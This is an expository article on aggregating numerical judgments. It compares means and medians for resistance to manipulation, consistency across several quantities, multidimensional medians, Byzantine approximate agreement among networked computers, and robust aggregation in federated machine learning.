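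Another defence of the median applies even if everybody is honest. Adding up strengths of feeling requires a common unit, and one friend's 9 may not mean the same as another's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes a similar case for medians in economics, where researchers often measure how a price change affects people by the money that would compensate them. Judging the change by the mean requires them to decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss, which they don't have to do with the median. But in the pizza example, using the median leads to a meal that one of the three friends can't eat.

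When medians decide the winner, extra votes from a candidate's supporters can also make that candidate lose. In another example on the website, five voters give A the scores 9, 6, 5, 3 and 0 and B the scores 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0, so A wins with a median of 5 to B's 4. Two more voters then give A 9 and B 7. A's median rises to 6, but B's rises to 7, so B wins. This can't happen with means if everyone scores both candidates, because each extra supporter adds more to A's total than to B's.

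### Committees whose members have useful information

Committee members may want to take each other's information into account. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, use the example of regional central banks that share an interest rate. Each bank knows most about the shocks in its own region, but a shock in one region affects the best policy in the others. In their model, a member's peak is

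γ × (own information) + (1 − γ) × (mean of the others' information),

where γ is the weight that members give to their own information. When γ is 1, members care only about what they know themselves, as in the earlier budget examples. At the other extreme, every member's information has the same weight, and they all want the same result.

Suppose three such members have information pointing to 30, 40 and 80, and they all want the mean, 50. If they report honestly, the mean gives them 50, so nobody has a reason to exaggerate. With the same reports, the median gives them 40, which none of them wants.

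Most committees are somewhere between these extremes. Grüner and Kiel, in *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, compared the mean and the median for different degrees of interdependence. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, found that when two conditions hold, the mean gives the members a higher total payoff than the median, whatever the committee's size or the degree of interdependence. The members' information must be uniformly distributed (spread evenly over a range), and whoever designs the procedure must choose the permitted reports optimally. In large committees, the mean also does better for many other distributions.

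Narrowing the range of permitted reports limits exaggeration, as it did for the nine budget players. To set that range well, a designer needs to know roughly where the members' peaks are.

The median also does poorly when reports are spread evenly. If the reports are honest, it is then only one third as efficient as the mean, compared with 64 per cent for a normal distribution. The mean can keep an advantage even when members care only about their own information and everyone exaggerates. Suppose 100 people have peaks drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and they know each other's peaks. In equilibrium, the mean of their reports is typically about 1.4 points from the mean of their true peaks, while the median is about 2.9 points from it.

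Rosar's comparison also depends on how members' losses grow with the result's distance from their peaks. According to Gershkov and colleagues, Rosar assumes quadratic preferences, as do Grüner and Kiel, so a result twice as far from a member's peak is four times as bad for that member. This assumption favours the mean, whereas losses proportional to distance would favour the median.

### A single switch between two camps

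When a group is divided, a single player can also move the median much more than the mean. Suppose four players are at 0 and five are at 100. The median is 100 and the mean is 55.6. If one player switches from 100 to 0, the median falls to 0, while the mean falls only to 44.4.

On some lists of scores from 0 to 100, changing one player's score can move the median by the full 100 points. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith use such a list in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* to show how sensitive the median can be. To completely hide one person's contribution to the median, a statistician would have to add so much random noise that the published figure would be useless. They also point out that one change moves the median much less on typical lists.

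Close splits are common in small groups. If each of nine players is equally likely to be in either camp, the split is five to four about half of the time. With 101 players, the split is 51 to 50 about 16 per cent of the time. A wide gap in the middle also makes the median a poor estimator. Its variance is 1/(4*nf*²), where *n* is the number of players and *f* is the density at the median, so the variance is large when hardly anyone is near the middle.

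The mean changes gradually as players move from one camp to the other, but it may produce a result nobody wants. For example, if a budget of 0 closes a village school and a budget of 100 covers the cost of running it, a budget of 55.6 could leave the village paying for a school that can't open.

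## Does the median still work for several quantities at once?

Many groups have to choose several numbers together. A panel may forecast employment and output, a council may divide money between schools and roads, and residents may decide how far north and east to put a clinic. Each group can find a mean by averaging each quantity. But finding a median requires sorting, and points on a map have no natural order from lowest to highest. A group can still take a separate median for each quantity, but those medians may be inconsistent with each other or produce an outcome that every player dislikes.

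### Estimates that contradict each other

Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and GDP (total output). GDP must equal productivity times employment, and each expert's figures satisfy this.

| | Productivity (€ per worker) | Employment (millions) | GDP (€ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
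| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 | 3,016 |

The median productivity times the median employment is €2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. They differ because Expert 3 gave the median estimates for productivity and employment, while Expert 1 gave the median estimate for GDP.

The means are also inconsistent. Mean productivity times mean employment is €3,090 billion, which is €74 billion more than the mean GDP estimate, because the experts who gave higher productivity estimates gave lower employment estimates.

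Means preserve the relation between the quantities when it is a sum. If every committee member submits a budget that adds up to 100, the means also add up to 100. The medians may not, which is why the Karlsruhe budget experiment had to rescale them. When the relation is a product, the panel could use geometric means. In a group of three, the geometric mean of a quantity is the cube root of its three estimates multiplied together. The geometric means of productivity and employment multiply to about €3,004 billion, which is also the geometric mean of the GDP estimates. But a single expert can still move a geometric mean as far as they like.

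Yes-or-no questions can cause the same trouble. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the median answer is the majority's answer. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, one expert believes that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level in 2050, that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and therefore that it will be ice-free. A second expert agrees about the gases but not about their effect. A third agrees about the effect but expects lower levels of gas. The second and third both deny that the ocean will be ice-free. The majority answer is therefore yes to each premise but no to the conclusion.

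### What the group has to give up

Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid such contradictions while meeting some other modest-looking conditions. The theorem applies when at least three variables depend on each other in a way that doesn't reduce to links between pairs. In the forecast, for example, any two of the panel's medians are compatible, but all three together are not. For problems like this, no rule meets all six of these conditions:

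- The rule works for any individual estimates, provided that each member's own estimates are consistent.
- The group's results are consistent.
- All members count equally.
- When members are split between two complete sets of estimates, the rule has no built-in preference for either set.
- The result for each variable depends only on the members' estimates of that variable.
- If a member switches to the group's result, the result stays the same.

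Separate medians fail only the consistency condition, while separate means also fail the last condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the mean is 15, but it rises if someone switches from 10 to 15.

Dietrich and List also show that if a rule accepts all consistent estimates and violates either of the last two conditions, some member can sometimes move the group's figure for a variable towards their own by misreporting that variable or another one. A group that insists on the first four conditions therefore can't have a rule that is safe from manipulation. Otherwise, the last two conditions look the easiest to drop, because it isn't obvious why a panel's GDP forecast should ignore what its members said about productivity and employment.

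One practical solution is to take medians for some of the variables and calculate the rest, but the results then depend on which variables the panel votes on.

| Variables the panel votes on | Productivity (€ per worker) | Employment (millions) | GDP (€ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and employment | 106,000 | 26.0 | 2,756 |
| Productivity and GDP | 106,000 | 27.4 | 2,900 |
| Employment and GDP | 111,500 | 26.0 | 2,900 |

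Dietrich and List suggest this method for problems in which some variables clearly determine the others. In an economy or a climate system, where everything affects everything else, the choice may be arbitrary.

The method also protects only the variables that the panel votes on. Suppose the panel votes on productivity and employment, but Expert 1 cares mainly about the GDP forecast. Expert 1 can report employment of 27.4 million instead of 25 million, which raises the calculated GDP from €2,756 billion to Expert 1's own estimate of €2,900 billion.

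The medians don't contradict each other if the group's members fall in the same order on every variable. One member is then in the middle on everything, and the medians are that member's own consistent estimates. The three experts' order changes between variables, because Expert 2 has the lowest estimate for productivity and the highest for employment. Contradictions also become unlikely in a very large group that meets the strict conditions of the jury theorem, since its medians approach the true values, which are consistent.

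Separate medians are also safe for choosing an interval, such as the start and end of a meeting. Each member's start is before their end, so the median start can't be later than the median end. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, shows that for odd-sized groups, taking separate medians is the only rule that is strategyproof and efficient and treats members alike. For even-sized groups, no rule has all three properties.

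With several quantities, however, members can gain by colluding, which they couldn't do with a single quantity. Suppose three people want a meeting to run from 8:00 to 15:00, from 10:00 to 17:00, and from 12:00 to 19:00. The medians are 10:00 and 17:00. If the first person cares mostly about the start and the third mostly about the end, they can trade. The third asks for a start at 8:00 and the first asks for an end at 19:00, which moves the medians to 8:00 and 19:00.

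### A separate median for each coordinate

When the quantities are independent, the separate medians can't contradict each other. Together they form the *coordinate-wise median*, the point whose coordinate on each axis is the median of the players' coordinates on that axis. It keeps much of the single median's protection against outliers, which can't move any coordinate arbitrarily far until they make up about half of the group. If players only want to minimize the straight-line distance between the result and their peak, the rule is also strategyproof, because no player can bring any coordinate closer to their peak by misreporting.

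The coordinate-wise median does depend on which quantities the group votes on. Suppose three council members propose these budgets, in millions of euros.

| Member | Schools | Roads | Total | Schools minus roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If the council votes on schools and roads separately, it spends €1 million on each. If it votes on the total and the difference instead, it spends €5 million, or €2.5 million on each, even though nobody has changed their mind. Whoever decides what the council votes on can therefore more than double its spending. Using means would give €1.67 million each either way. On a graph, switching to the total and the difference turns the axes by 45 degrees.

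Members can also gain by misreporting their preferences if they care about a combination of the two budgets. Suppose the council votes on schools and roads, and B mainly wants total spending of €5 million. If B asks for €4 million for roads instead of an honest €1 million, the median for roads rises to €4 million and the total to €5 million.

With three or more quantities, the coordinate-wise median can be worse for everyone than some other outcome. Suppose three players each want to give the whole budget to a different project, so their proposals are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The median for each project is 0, so no project gets any money. Rescaling can't help, because all the medians are 0. All three players would prefer an equal split, because its straight-line distance from each proposal is about 0.82, compared with 1 for (0,0,0).

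With only two quantities, the players in an odd-sized group can't all favor a move away from the two medians. Suppose there are nine players. At most four want the first quantity to move in the proposed direction, and at most four want the second to, so at least one player wants neither change. With three quantities, each change can have up to four supporters, so every one of the nine players could support at least one change.

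### The point with the least total distance

Another way to extend the median is to use distances instead of sorting. The median of a list of numbers minimises the total distance to them, and the *geometric median* minimises the total distance to a set of points in a plane or higher-dimensional space. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, compare it to a point that every player pulls towards their own position with the same force. The point comes to rest where the pulls cancel out.

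Since the strength of a pull doesn't depend on distance, a player who moves directly away from the geometric median doesn't move it, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) note in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*. A minority of outliers can't move the median arbitrarily far. If the median were very far from the majority, the majority's pulls would all point back in nearly the same direction and outweigh the minority's. Some machine-learning systems use the geometric median for this reason, to combine contributions from many users when a few may be malicious.

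Rotating the axes doesn't change distances, so the geometric median is about €1.63 million for schools and the same for roads, whichever pair of quantities the council votes on. For the three players with different favourite projects, it is the equal split.

The geometric median still depends on the units. If the council records roads in thousands of euros and schools in millions, differences over roads dominate the distances, and the geometric median is exactly B's budget. If it swaps the units, the geometric median is C's budget. This problem doesn't arise for a clinic's location, where both coordinates are in kilometres, but it does for quantities with no common unit, such as the number of workers and GDP in euros.

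The geometric median isn't strategyproof either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with three players, one extremely far away. Suppose that player's peak is to the east, another's is at the centre of the map, and the third's is 2 kilometres north of the centre. The three players' pulls cancel when their directions are a third of a turn apart.

| Third player's report | Geometric median | Distance from third player's peak |
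|---|---|---|
| 2 km north (honest) | 0.58 km east, 1.00 km north | 1.15 km |
| 3 km north | 0.87 km east, 1.50 km north | 1.00 km |

The gain here is modest, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in some situations a player can, by misreporting, bring the result closer to their peak by any factor. Their proof places the other players almost on a line and the misreporting player's peak at a very precise point, so large gains are probably rare. In a large group whose positions are drawn independently from a smooth distribution over at least five quantities, the possible gain almost certainly stays below a limit that depends on the distribution.

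They also warn of a possible vicious cycle. A player's best misreport tends to be closer to the line along which the others already disagree. If everybody misreports this way, the group may decide only its most divisive issue and ignore the rest.

### Medians that don't depend on the coordinates

Statisticians have looked for rules that pick the same point however the axes are turned or stretched. One is Tukey's median, which Chen and Tyler (2002) describe in *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median*. In a plane, a point's *depth* is the smallest number of players on either side of any line through it, counting those on the line. Tukey's median is the deepest point. Stretching or turning the plane doesn't change which side of a line a player is on, so it doesn't change the depths.

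This median can break down with fewer outliers. In *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, Donoho and Gasko (1992) show that its breakdown point with *d* quantities is at least 1/(*d* + 1). It is therefore guaranteed to withstand outliers making up just under a third of the group for two quantities, a quarter for three and a tenth for nine.

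When a group is measured on *d* quantities, there is always a point with at least 1/(*d* + 1) of the members, outliers included, on each side of every line (or plane, in higher dimensions) through it. If a point is outside the region that the ordinary players occupy, some line through it has only outliers on one side. Its depth, meaning the smallest share of members on one side of any line through it, is then at most the share of outliers. If that share is below 1/(*d* + 1), the point can't be the deepest.

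When the ordinary players are spread symmetrically around a centre, the breakdown point can reach one third for any number of quantities. Every line through the centre has half of the ordinary players on each side. If outliers make up a share *s* of the group, the centre's depth is at least (1 − *s*)/2 of the group, while a far-off point's depth is at most *s*. These bounds are equal when *s* is one third.

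Discarding outliers and averaging the rest does no better than the guarantee. Donoho and Gasko found that several rules of this kind have breakdown points of at most 1/(*d* + 1). With nine quantities, outliers making up a tenth of the group can move the results of these rules arbitrarily far, even if the other players' values are perfectly symmetrical.

Some coordinate-free medians also lack robustness. In a plane, the Oja median is the point that minimises the total area of the triangles it forms with each pair of players. According to *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016), its breakdown point is 2/(*n* + 2) when outliers join a group of *n*, so two outliers can move it arbitrarily far, however large the group is.

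More elaborate rules can follow every change of coordinates and still withstand extreme values from nearly half of the group. In a reply to Davies and Gather, Rousseeuw (2005) gives their breakdown point for n players and d quantities as ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n, which is 49 per cent for 100 players and two quantities. One such rule takes the mean of the tightest cluster containing about half of the players. Rousseeuw also proves that any rule that follows every change of coordinates and has a higher breakdown point must sometimes give a result at the edge of the players' positions or outside them.

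### Why honesty requires fixed axes

None of these coordinate-free rules makes the council's vote both strategyproof and independent of its axes. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) studies players who care only about the straight-line distance from the result to their peak. Its theorem covers rules that treat players alike, adopt any point that everyone reports, shift the result equally when all reports shift together, and limit how far one player can move the result. Any such rule that is strategyproof must take an order statistic in each coordinate, along one fixed set of perpendicular axes. The order statistic can't be the lowest or highest value, so with three players it must be the median.

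For a single quantity, the corresponding conditions also led to order statistics, but the need for axes is new. These players care only about distance, so their preferences don't favour north and east over any other pair of perpendicular directions. Earlier results for more than two dimensions mostly assumed that players could care more about one coordinate than another, which gives the axes a role from the start. Jia shows that a strategyproof rule must have fixed axes even when preferences don't. The council therefore has to choose axes, which it can do before anyone votes.

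Taking the median of each quantity separately also may not minimise the total distance to the players' peaks. Suppose 50 people want €1 million for schools and nothing for roads, 50 want the reverse, and one wants no spending at all. Both medians are 0, so nothing is spent, which only one of the 101 people wants. The total distance to the players' peaks is 100, compared with about 71 if schools and roads each get half a million.

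This is close to the worst case for two quantities, in which the total distance is √2, or about 1.41, times the minimum. For *d* quantities, the best previous guarantee was √*d*, which allows the total to be ten times the minimum when there are 100 quantities. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, replaced it with a limit that holds for any number of quantities:

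√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55.

They also constructed examples that approach this limit as the number of quantities grows, so the limit cannot be much lower when there are many quantities.

Jia proves that no strategyproof rule has a better worst case than the median if it treats players alike and the group has at least three members. The main comparison is with the other order statistics, such as the second-lowest of five numbers in some coordinate. Reversing that axis turns the second-lowest into the fourth-lowest without changing the rule's worst case. The median is always between these two results, and the total distance at a point between two others can't exceed the larger of their totals, so the median's worst case is no worse than theirs. With several coordinates, the same argument uses the corners of a box around the median.

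Treating players unequally can help a small group. With four players and at least three quantities, the coordinate-wise median's worst-case total distance is at least 1.49 times the minimum. Counting one player's report twice lowers this ratio to 1.41, even though the total distance still counts each player once. The benefit of unequal treatment disappears as the group grows.

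## What if outliers tell different players different things?

In every example so far, an outlier gave everyone the same number at any given time. Computers on a network often have no central collector. Each computer sends its number to the others and computes the aggregate from the messages it receives, so a faulty or hostile computer can send each of the others a different number.

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied what the other players can still achieve. They had in mind tasks such as synchronising clocks, where the computers need nearly the same time but not exactly the same time. In their *approximate agreement* problem, players exchange numbers in rounds and must finish with numbers that meet two conditions:

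- The honest players' final numbers are all within a chosen small distance of each other.
- Each of those numbers lies between the lowest and highest numbers that the honest players started with.

Without the second condition, everyone could simply choose 0. Here, an honest player follows the procedure, and a liar is any player who doesn't, even if the cause is a broken part. Honest players know the largest possible number of liars, *f*, but not who the liars are.

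### Three players are too few

Suppose two honest players hold 10 and 20. A third player reports 0 to the first and 100 to the second, and each honest player takes the median of the three numbers they have.

| Honest player's number | Numbers on that player's list | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 10, 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 10, 20, 100 | 20 |

Neither player moves, and the liar can repeat the lies in every round. The lies prevent agreement because they differ, not because they are extreme. If the liar had told both players 0, both would have moved to 10 and agreed at once.

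A better formula wouldn't help, because the player at 10 can't tell which of the other two is lying. If the liar sent 0, the honest numbers are 10 and 20, so the player's new number must not be below 10. If the liar sent 20, the honest numbers are 0 and 10, so the new number must not be above 10. The player therefore has to stay at 10, and by the same reasoning the player at 20 has to stay at 20.

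Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, use this argument for rules that calculate each new number from the latest round alone. It extends to larger groups in which a third or more of the players may be liars. Divide such a group into three camps, each no larger than *f*, and let the camps play the parts of the three players. Without signed messages, the number of players *n* must therefore satisfy

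n > 3f.

Nine players can cope with two liars but not with three. Dolev and colleagues credit *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) with a proof of this limit that also covers other procedures. If every number instead reaches one trusted place, the median's breakdown point is about one half.

### How a fourth player helps

Suppose three honest players hold 10, 12 and 20, and a liar sends them 0, 100 and 12 respectively. Each honest player drops the highest and lowest of the four numbers and averages the other two.

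| Honest player's number | Number from the liar | Numbers left after trimming | New number | Plain mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 12 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 100 | 12, 20 | 16 | 35.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 12, 12 | 12 | 13.5 |

The distance between the lowest and highest honest numbers halves, from 10 to 5. With plain averaging it would grow to 25.

Trimming keeps the new numbers within the range of the honest ones. If a lie is above every honest number, it is the highest on the list, so the player drops it. The player also drops a lie below every honest number, because it is the lowest. Any remaining lie is within the honest range.

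The spread shrinks because the honest players' lists differ only in what the liar sent. After trimming, the lower number on one player's list can't be above the upper number on another's. The first two players, for example, have 10 and 12 on one list and 12 and 20 on the other, so their lower numbers are 2 apart and their upper numbers are 8 apart. These two gaps can't overlap, and both are inside the honest range, so together they can't exceed its width of 10. Each player then averages their two numbers, so their results are at most half of 10, or 5, apart.

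If the spread halves every round, ten rounds reduce it from 10 to less than 0.01. But the players don't know the honest spread, so each player uses the spread of the numbers they receive in the first round to decide how many rounds to run. The player who hears 100 sees a spread of 90 and plans 14 rounds. If the liar had said a million, that player would have planned 27. A liar can delay the finish this way, and Dolev and colleagues acknowledge that the delay has no upper limit.

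### Where the median and the trimmed mean part ways

Dropping the highest and lowest numbers and averaging the rest gives the ordinary median when there are four numbers, but the two rules differ when there are five, and players who use the median can get stuck again. Suppose four honest players hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a liar tells each of them their own number. The players at 0 see three 0s and two 1s, so their median is 0, while the players at 1 see three 1s and two 0s, so their median is 1. Nobody changes their number, even though only one of the five players is lying.

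If they instead drop the highest and lowest numbers and average the other three, the players at 0 move to 1/3 and those at 1 move to 2/3. The trimmed mean includes numbers from both camps, whereas the liar can choose which camp's number becomes the median.

When there may be up to *f* liars, Dolev and colleagues drop the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers, then average only the lowest remaining number and every *f*th one after it. Suppose two of seven players are liars and the honest ones are at 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the liars again repeat each honest player's own number back to them, the two honest groups end up 2/3 apart when players average all three remaining numbers, but only 1/2 apart when they average just the first and third.

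In general, each round divides the spread by at least

⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1,

which is the number of survivors that each player averages. With 100 players, the spread shrinks by a factor of at least 98 if there is one liar, 8 if there are ten, and 2 if there are 33.

No rule that always stays within the honest range can guarantee faster progress in a single round. With four players, such a rule must turn 0, 0, 0, 1 into 0, because the 1 could be a lie, and 0, 1, 1, 1 into 1, because the 0 could be. Changing one number in the first list gives 0, 0, 1, 1, and changing another gives the second list. The result rises by 1 over these two steps, so at least one step raises it by 1/2 or more. A single liar can show one honest player the list before that step and another the list after it, which leaves their results at least 1/2 apart.

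The limit of *f* liars applies to each round separately. More than *f* players can fail over the whole process, because a player who recovers from a fault can rejoin by sending any number and averaging the replies as usual.

### Signed messages and late ones

Digital signatures make it harder for a liar to tell different players different things, because a player who receives a signed number can prove to the others who sent it. In the three-player example, the honest players can compare the signed 0 with the signed 100, exclude the liar, and both move to 15.

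The liar's best remaining option is to get only one of the two players to accept a number. If the first player accepts 0, they drop 0 and 20 and stay at 10. The second player, who has already excluded the liar, averages 10 and 20 and moves to 15, so the gap between the players still halves, from 10 to 5. *Optimal Clock Synchronization with Signatures* (Lenzen and Loss, 2022) shows that with signatures, the honest players can reach approximate agreement whenever fewer than half of the group are liars. Each halving takes two rounds of messages instead of one, and the guarantee fails if a liar can forge signatures.

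It also depends on messages arriving within a known time. When messages can take arbitrarily long, a player can't tell a silent liar from a slow honest player, so it can wait for only *n* − *f* numbers. Two honest players' lists may then differ in up to 2*f* places, *f* because of lies and *f* because some honest numbers have reached one player but not the other. For this case, the procedure by Dolev and colleagues needs more than five times as many players as liars.

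In 2004, Ittai Abraham, Yonatan Amit and Danny Dolev brought the required number of players back down to more than three times *f*, according to *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer, 2024). They did this by making sure that any two honest players had numbers from at least *n* − *f* of the same players. Signatures can't lower the requirement further in such a network. Approximate agreement is still an achievement there, because no procedure without random choices can guarantee *exact* agreement if even one player might crash.

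### When players hear only some of the others

In a large network, each player may hear from only a few others. Vaidya and colleagues consider players who drop the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers they receive, then average the rest with their own. Each player must hear from at least 2*f* + 1 others, or trimming could leave them with only their own number.

With at most one liar, hearing from the required three neighbours isn't enough to guarantee agreement. Suppose a player sits at each corner of a cube and hears from the three neighbours along the edges. The four players on the top face hold 0, and the four on the bottom face hold 1. A player on top hears 0, 0 and 1, drops one 0 and the 1, and stays at 0. The players on the bottom stay at 1 for the same reason, so the group never agrees, even if everyone is honest.

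*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a much denser network with the same problem. One version has 100 players in two clusters of 50. Each player is linked to everyone in their own cluster and to one player in the other. You would have to remove 50 players to split this network, yet if one cluster starts at 0 and the other at 1, nobody's number changes. Each player treats the only number from the other cluster as a possible lie and discards it. The clusters resist outsiders as cohesive sets do in median networks, but here the outsiders are honest.

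Vaidya and colleagues found the exact condition for avoiding such a stalemate. It covers every way of setting aside up to *f* players as possible liars and forming two separate camps from some or all of the rest. Each time, at least one camp must have a member who hears from at least *f* + 1 players outside that camp, not counting those set aside. Otherwise, the liars can keep the camps apart by sending low numbers to the lower camp and high numbers to the upper one.

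A network can meet this condition with few links. For example, 2*f* + 1 players can form a core in which everyone has links to everyone else, while each player outside the core has links to every core player and no one else. With 100 players and one possible liar, this takes 294 links, compared with 4,950 if every pair of players has a link.

Checking an existing network is harder. Zhang and colleagues use a related measure: of any two separate groups, at least one must have a member with 2*f* + 1 or more links outside the group. This guarantees agreement when each honest player has at most *f* liars among their neighbours. They prove that testing for this property is computationally intractable in general. But in large random networks, where every pair has the same independent chance of a link, roughly the number of links that makes a network hard to split apart is also enough to give it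 this property.

### Shared training of machine-learning models

Many computers can train a machine-learning model together by each proposing changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A server usually averages the proposals. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, show that one participant can give any weighted average any value, just as one committee member can with a plain mean when the scale has no ends. Taking a trimmed mean of each parameter prevents this if fewer than half of the participants are hostile, since every proposal goes to one trusted server. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) shows that the result's squared distance from the honest mean is at most a multiple of the honest proposals' variance. With ten participants, that multiple is 0.84 if one is hostile and 36 if four are. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient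 Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that no rule can improve on the trimmed mean's robustness by more than a constant factor. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run open to anyone. The run scores the proposals, then scales those it accepts relative to their median size so that no huge one can dominate. Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found that the plain mean did better than robust rules when attackers could only mislabel training examples and the participants' data differed enough.
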